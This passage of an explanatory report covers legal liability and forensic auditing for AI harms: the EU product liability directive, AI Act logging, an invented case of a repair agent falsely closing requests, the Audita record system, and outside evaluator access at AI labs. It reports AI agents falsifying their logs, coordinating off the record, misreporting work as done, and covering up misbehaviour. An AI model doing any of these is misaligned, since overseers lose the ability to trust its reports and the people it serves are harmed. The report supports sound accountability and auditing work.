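The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) changes who has to prove what and treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release, so a learned fault can be a defect.

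Suppose a driverless car sold in 2027 injures a pedestrian. Her claim could proceed as follows:

1. She presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a video in which the car does not brake.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the material understandably.
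3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the car was defective.
4. If it complies but technical complexity still makes the defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes what she cannot prove, provided that she shows it is likely.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

Complexity alone is not enough at the fourth step. But an expert could test the car against similar ones to show that a defect is likely, without tracing the failure to any weight or training example. This answers much of Fernández Llorca and colleagues' worry that experts would struggle to prove a defect even with the training data and logs.

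The manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect arose after it sold the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect is due to software that the manufacturer still controls, for instance through updates. A carmaker that can still update its cars could therefore not argue in its defence that a car learned the faulty behaviour after the sale.

The cause can still matter under another defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own ignorance is no excuse. A model's broad misconduct after training on insecure code might have met this test in 2024, but could hardly meet it now. Countries may limit or abolish this defence, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

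The directive provides compensation only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it does not cover a refused loan. It also excludes property used only for work and data used for work. A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the bank's applicants more. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims based on fault, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so these claims remain subject to each country's own rules.

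National governments had until 9 December 2026 to write the product directive into their own law. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, while another 12 countries had started and 13 had reported no significant progress. The count does not seem to include Germany as finished, although A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its new act on 27 October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government still expected to meet the deadline. A directive binds governments, so if a country is late, a victim there generally cannot enforce it directly against a private manufacturer.

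National versions of the directive also differ, although it is meant to prevent this. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the condition about difficulty, which makes the presumption easier to obtain. German courts can order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and regulators. This could matter a great deal when a carmaker has bought its driving software from another company and does not hold the training record.

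### Logs and human oversight

A disclosure order produces little evidence if nobody kept records. The directive requires a defendant to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never logged its system's decisions does not breach the order by failing to produce those logs. Bryson suggests treating missing records as negligence, which would close this gap, but the directive contains no such rule.

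The EU's AI Act addresses the problem in advance for high-risk systems, which include programs that assess a person's creditworthiness. These systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both the developer and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is short for a case like the Etzionis', in which the bank had used its program for three years. The logs also don't show how a system came to act as it did. For attribution, the Act's duty to keep technical documentation for ten years is more useful, because it covers design choices and the origin of the training data.

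The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. *Beyond the Iudex Threshold* (Albert and Brown, 2024) supports this approach, arguing that intent and causation are poor tools for regulating judgements that a machine learned and its makers never planned. It proposes banning some high-risk judgements, regulating the rest according to risk, and having people act as the machine's conscience.

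A human overseer can overrule a program's refusal of a loan without knowing why the program refused it, but she has to notice that the refusal is wrong. Judging by the radiologists and doctors who accepted false suggestions, she often won't. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, raises the possibility that machines should not make some decisions at all, which would avoid relying on her to notice errors.

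None of these duties applies yet. In 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. European courts will therefore be able to order companies to disclose logs almost a year before the AI Act requires any company to keep them.

### Careful and careless developers

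Bathaee opposes a general rule of strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if the developers were careful. He argues that such a rule cannot encourage precautions and insurance, as it is supposed to, if developers cannot predict what their systems will do. He also argues that the risk of ruinous claims would keep small companies out of the market.

But many precautions work without such predictions. Suppose a careless carmaker causes ten accidents a year and a careful one causes two, and each accident costs €1 million. If both pay for every accident, care saves €8 million a year and is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Neither company has to predict which accidents will happen. OpenAI's experiments after the July attack support this, because restoring the company's standard instructions greatly reduced attacks outside the task without anyone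 predicting what a particular agent would do.

Bathaee's point about insurance is stronger. Insurers set prices from past accidents, and a new kind of AI system has no accident record. One rare disaster could bankrupt a small developer that had done everything right, while a large developer would survive. He accepts strict liability for the most dangerous uses and otherwise proposes a sliding scale. If people supervise a system, courts would examine how reasonably they relied on it. If it acts alone, its maker or user would be liable for poor testing, weak limits or careless monitoring. The less transparent the system, the easier it would be to establish this liability. Courts would still have to judge people's conduct, but not trace a learned behaviour to its source.

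If the law ignores the cause, the compensation it requires can also be too low to deter deliberate wrongdoing. If a bank discriminates on purpose, does €1 million of harm and expects to be caught one time in four, it would pay €250,000 in compensation on average. To deter it, the penalty would have to be four times the harm. Courts can justify such a penalty only if they know the harm was deliberate, so rules about intent remain necessary. The new laws allow such rules, because AB 316 concerns only civil claims and the directive leaves claims on other grounds, such as fault, to national law.

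Presumptions can still make it less likely that anyone finds out the cause. Under the directive, the court presumes a defect if a manufacturer refuses to disclose its records. A company that would rather pay than open its files could accept this, compensate the victim and keep the cause to itself. The victim would lose nothing, but other companies using similar training data would not learn what had gone wrong.

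## How to audit when the cause may stay unknown

An audit can be useful even if it doesn't narrow the explanations to one cause, because each test rules some out. The order of the tests matters, since a hasty repair can destroy evidence for later tests. An invented incident shows how an audit could proceed.

### The boiler that nobody repaired

A housing association uses an AI agent to handle tenants' repair requests. A supplier built the agent by fine-tuning a language model licensed from a third company. On 2 March, the agent marks a broken boiler as repaired although no engineer has visited, and the tenant ends up in hospital with hypothermia. The association finds that the agent falsely closed 120 (6 per cent) of the 2,000 requests it handled in the previous two weeks. Before that, it had falsely closed almost none.

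In January, the association had switched off a check that stopped the agent from closing a request without an engineer's report, because the reports often arrived late. On 16 February, a manager added a line to the system prompt telling the agent to close urgent requests within 24 hours. The same day, the supplier installed a new version of the agent, with a newer licensed model and new fine-tuning data from the association's old repair records.

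The auditor begins by copying the weights of both versions, the prompts, the settings, the logs and the agent's memory before anyone repairs the system. Agents can falsify their own logs, as some of OpenAI's did in July, so she also compares the logs with location data from the engineers' vans, which the agent could not alter. The location data confirms that nobody visited the tenant.

Next, she reproduces the act. She runs the same request 200 times in a test copy of the system, because the model's answers vary, and the agent falsely closes it in 60 runs, or 30 per cent. Even if it had never done so, she could not have ruled the behaviour out. When an act never occurs in n runs, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about

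3 / n,

which is 1.5 per cent for 200 runs. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, she would need about 3,000 runs.

A bad act doesn't show that a model knowingly did wrong. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers who followed up on worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Here, the calendar still listed a visit that the engineer had cancelled, so the agent may have believed the visit took place. The auditor deletes the visit from the calendar and repeats the test. The agent still closes the request in 57 of 200 runs, so the calendar explains little or none of the behaviour.

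She then changes the configuration and the model version separately, with 200 runs for each combination:

| Version | False closures without the 24-hour line | False closures with the 24-hour line |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 2 |
| New | 4 | 60 |

Either change alone has little effect, but together they produce false closures in 30 per cent of runs. When she switches the check back on, the agent tries to close the request just as often, but the software blocks every attempt. The missing check therefore didn't cause the agent's behaviour, but it let that behaviour harm the tenant.

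The new version differs from the old one in both its licensed model and its fine-tuning data. In 3,000 of the 50,000 repair records used for fine-tuning, the association's staff had closed a request before anyone visited, apparently to meet a target. The supplier trains five models without these records and five without a random 3,000. The models trained without the suspicious records falsely close the request in 9 per cent of runs on average, the others in 29 per cent, and the two groups' results do not overlap. The agent evidently learned much of the behaviour from those records. But 9 per cent is well above the old version's 1 per cent, and the licensed model's owner refuses to disclose how it trained the model.

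The auditor gives the missing check a degree of responsibility of 1, because restoring it alone would have prevented the false closure. The repair records are harder to grade because, without them, the agent would still have closed the request about 9 times in 100, and nobody can establish whether 2 March would have been one of those times. She can report only that the records raised the risk by about 20 percentage points. She also finds an e-mail from one of the supplier's engineers pointing out that some repairs seemed to be complete before they had begun. Nobody followed this up, which is good evidence of a human error.

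Her report gives each finding the confidence it deserves:

- Established: the agent closed the request without a visit, and the missing check allowed this to take effect.
- Established: the new version and the 24-hour line together made false closures much more common.
- Probable: most of the increase came from the old repair records, and the supplier should have noticed the problem.
- Undetermined: whether the rest came from the training of the licensed model or from bad records that the search missed.

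An "undetermined" finding should state what evidence is missing and who holds it, so that a court can order its disclosure. Otherwise, the model's owner gains by withholding it. The association can restore the check immediately, because that repair doesn't depend on the undetermined part of the cause.

| Step | What it can rule out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the records | Changes to the evidence after the incident | Taking the system out of service |
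| Reproduce the act | A misunderstanding, or a rate above a chosen limit | A realistic test copy and many runs |
| Change the configuration | Settings and instructions that made no difference | A few hundred runs for each combination |
| Compare versions | An update as the source of behaviour that the old version already showed | Keeping old versions in working order |
| Retrain without the suspected cause | Data that made no measurable difference | Affordable for fine-tuning, prohibitive for the largest models |
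| Grade the causes | Facts whose absence would have changed nothing | Expert time, and disputes over which facts to include |

Mökander and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit, which they treat as complementary: code audits review source code, functionality audits examine the rationale behind decisions, and impact audits measure the effects of a system's outputs. In the boiler case, a code audit could have found the missing check but not the misleading repair records, and an impact audit would have found 120 false closures without explaining them.

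### What to keep beforehand

The auditor could run these tests only because the association and its supplier had kept the necessary records.

| Record | What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every training example, with its source and date, and the rules for filtering | Finding suspected examples and training without them |
| Objectives | The rewards or scores at each stage of training, and how much each counted | Checking whether the harmful act would have scored well |
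| Prompts, settings and code | Every change, with its author, time, reason and approval | Restoring an old configuration and establishing who decided what |
| Model versions | The weights before and after each stage, with the software that runs them | Comparing versions |
| Actions | Inputs, outputs, tool calls, written reasoning and the contents of memory | Reproducing the act |

Storage is seldom a good excuse for not keeping old versions of a fine-tuned model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a hundred versions would fit on one large hard drive. Logs of actions are harder to keep because they contain personal information, such as tenants' messages about their health. An operator has to protect these logs and eventually delete them.

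Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, to continuously store its sensor data, internal state and actions. They and their colleagues later drafted an open standard for such recorders in social robots and tested the idea in staged accidents. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping in cars now require a simpler recorder, which stores events such as when the system switched on and when it prompted the driver to take over. Such a record can show whether a person or the system was driving, but it would not show why Uber's system kept reclassifying the woman in Tempe.

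An ethical black box, like an aircraft's flight recorder, records how a machine behaves in use but not how it was built. It would have captured the agent's false closure of the boiler request, but not the repair records from which the agent learned to do this. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the recorder. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists an October post that warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and recommends that developers treat monitoring tools as critical to security.

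### Committing to a procedure

People can rewrite records too. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes that an organisation publish a cryptographic commitment to its decision procedure before using it. The commitment is a short string of characters computed from the procedure and a secret random number. Outsiders cannot work out the procedure from the string, and the organisation cannot later produce a different procedure that matches it.

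The organisation can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could prove that it reached a decision by the procedure it had committed to, while keeping the procedure secret. Kroll and colleagues call this guarantee procedural regularity, meaning that everyone was subject to the same rule and nobody chose the rule to suit a particular case.

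Cryptographers have since extended such proofs to language models. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That is too slow for routine decisions but could be practical for a disputed one, if the company committed to the weights beforehand.

A procedure that applies the same rule to everyone can still be unfair, and committing to it doesn't show where it came from. The bank could commit to either model B or model C and prove that it treated all applicants by the same rule. If it had instead committed to its data and weights at each step of training, it could not invent a new history after someone complained. An auditor can also commit to her tests before she sees any results, which would answer the suspicion that she picked the tests that favoured one side.

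### Audita

Audita, which Du and Chen published in August 2026, combines a tamper-evident record with a calculation of responsibility. They designed it for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors that send one another commands. Harm in such a group may involve several companies with reasons to blame one another.

Every message in Audita contains its author, its content, a list of the earlier messages the author acted on, the effect the author intends, and a digital signature. Listing an earlier message counts as an admission that the author acted because of it. At regular intervals, Audita combines all new messages into a single fingerprint that also depends on the previous fingerprint. The supplier, operator, insurer and regulator each hold a copy, so if anyone changes an old message, the fingerprints no longer match.

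After a harm, the analysis proceeds as follows:

1. The operator defines the harm precisely, for example as a robot coming closer to a worker than the safety limit allows.
2. Audita traces the listed messages backwards from the harm and drops any command whose effect never reached it.
3. It grades each remaining participant on the Chockler–Halpern scale. A missing action, such as an order to halt that nobody gave, can also be a cause.
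4. It replays the events without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set amount.
5. It reports separately on duty, breach, causation and harm, the four elements of negligence.

The separation matters when someone contributed to a harm without doing anything wrong. In the boiler case, Audita could report that the manager's 24-hour line was a cause but broke no rule, and that the agent breached its duty to wait for an engineer's report. It would find that breach only if the association had kept the duty on its list when it switched off the check. When Du and Chen changed only the list of duties and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

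Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- Someone can replay the system exactly, with the same weights, software and random choices. If a supplier hosts the model and its answers vary, Audita can only estimate a cause's effect from repeated runs.
- Participants influence one another only through the recorded messages. OpenAI's agents broke a condition of this kind in July when they set up their own message board. In a test where 31 per cent of the coordination happened off the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not overstate anyone's.
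- Nobody steals a participant's signing key, so each signature identifies the real author.

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, with faults the researchers had inserted. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and true grades. For example, if the true grades are 1 and 0.5 and a method reports 1 and 0, its error is 0.5. A language model acting as a judge had an average error of 0.589, while Audita's was 0.159, even without access to the correct answers. In 138 of the 145 failures, the model that made a mistake and the one that should have prevented the harm were both responsible, so a judge that names only one model gives an incomplete answer in those cases.

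They also built a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated incidents, with structures based on public reports of 42 robot accidents. Audita made no errors on it and, unlike the AI judges, blamed nobody for genuine accidents. But the answer key uses the same definition of responsibility as Audita, so this result shows only that the calculation works on simulated events with complete records. On the real logs of Who&When, which nobody can replay, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than all three judging methods it was compared with.

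Forged messages led the analysis to blame an innocent participant in all 450 attempts when the record was unsigned, but never changed the verdict when it was signed. An insider with a valid key can still arrange events so that an innocent participant really does become a cause of the harm. Du and Chen did this in 600 incidents, and Audita correctly graded the innocent participants as causes but never as culpable, because they had breached no duty.

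Du and Chen prove a limit that also applies to human auditors. Suppose an auditor judges conduct only from the record. Her standard is sound if it clears everyone who followed their duties, and complete if it catches everyone whose wrong output caused harm. Now consider an engineer who follows every instruction but honestly misdiagnoses a boiler as safe, and harm results. A sound standard must clear him and a complete one must catch him, so no standard can be both. The record can prove that he followed the rules, but to catch his mistake, the auditor would need to know the right answer herself.

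Audita assigns responsibility for an event among agents and people, but it does not separate the effects of design and training on a model's behaviour. In the boiler case, it could establish that the agent closed the request without a report, but not whether the agent learned this from the repair records or the licensed model. Only the comparison of versions and the retraining addressed that question.

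### What investigators need to see

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors with only black-box access will miss failures they did not think to test for and will struggle to explain those they find. With white-box access, auditors can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study the model's activations and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They can also use documents, code and data to learn how the developers made the model. Casper and colleagues suggested protecting secrets by letting auditors work on the company's premises or through controlled connections.

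Later experiments such as *AuditBench* support the case for training data and documents more than the case for weights. In July 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents that asks for much of the same access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. Those about the misbehaviour itself include:

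- Which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active?
- How did the agents' reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did they try to deceive people or collude with one another?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

The questions about the root cause are:

- Did particular reinforcement learning runs reward the behaviour?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
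- Would the developer's planned remedies reliably deal with the cause?

METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would need to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. METR also recommends removing parts of the training data to test their effect. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much less time and access, so they could answer many of the questions about the misbehaviour but almost none about its root cause.

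### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for outside auditors.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the METR employees are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can criticise these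 redactions in public but cannot reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Excluding architecture probably matters less for attribution than it seems, because a learned behaviour is more likely to come from the data, the rewards or the training history. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it excludes architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or negotiate what they may look at.

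OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Some of this work is directly about where a model's behaviour comes from. Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to samples of the model's intermediate versions and training transcripts.

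But the access falls short of Altman's pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the projects are short pilots, that evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's project covers less than METR had proposed.

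In the boiler case, an interviewer who could speak only to selected staff could easily have missed the e-mail about the repair records. In October, METR asked for private interviews with staff, and for access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

### Secrets, money and independence

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Training details that would help an auditor find a cause could also help a competitor copy a model. Outside evaluators are also targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though neither incident had serious consequences. It has since spent more on security.

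Auditors can protect a company's secrets while checking its redactions on the public's behalf. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then publicly assessed whether the redactions and the reasons for them were justified (METR, 2026). In the boiler case, the licensed model's owner could similarly let an auditor search the training data and publish only whether it contained rewards for false reports of completed work.

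Money can also compromise an auditor. One of Anthropic's evaluators is Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Non-profits can bring their own funding, as METR did when it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. Money alone will therefore not produce enough independent audits.

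The shortage is a reason to match effort to harm. A wrongly closed request to fix a dripping tap may deserve only a look at the logs and a few dozen test runs, while a death could justify retraining a model several times. AI analysts can read more of the material, but a person has to check their conclusions.

Voluntary access also leaves the company free to refuse. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, investigations under their proposal would begin only after clearly defined events, and the law would protect some confidential information. Such a body could have ordered the licensed model's owner to open its training record, which might have allowed the auditor to identify the cause instead of reporting it as "undetermined".

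An Illinois audit mandate takes effect in 2028. Routine audits usually check whether a company follows its procedures, not what caused a particular harm. But they could confirm that a developer keeps its training data, old model versions and a history of changes, which an investigator cannot recreate after an incident.
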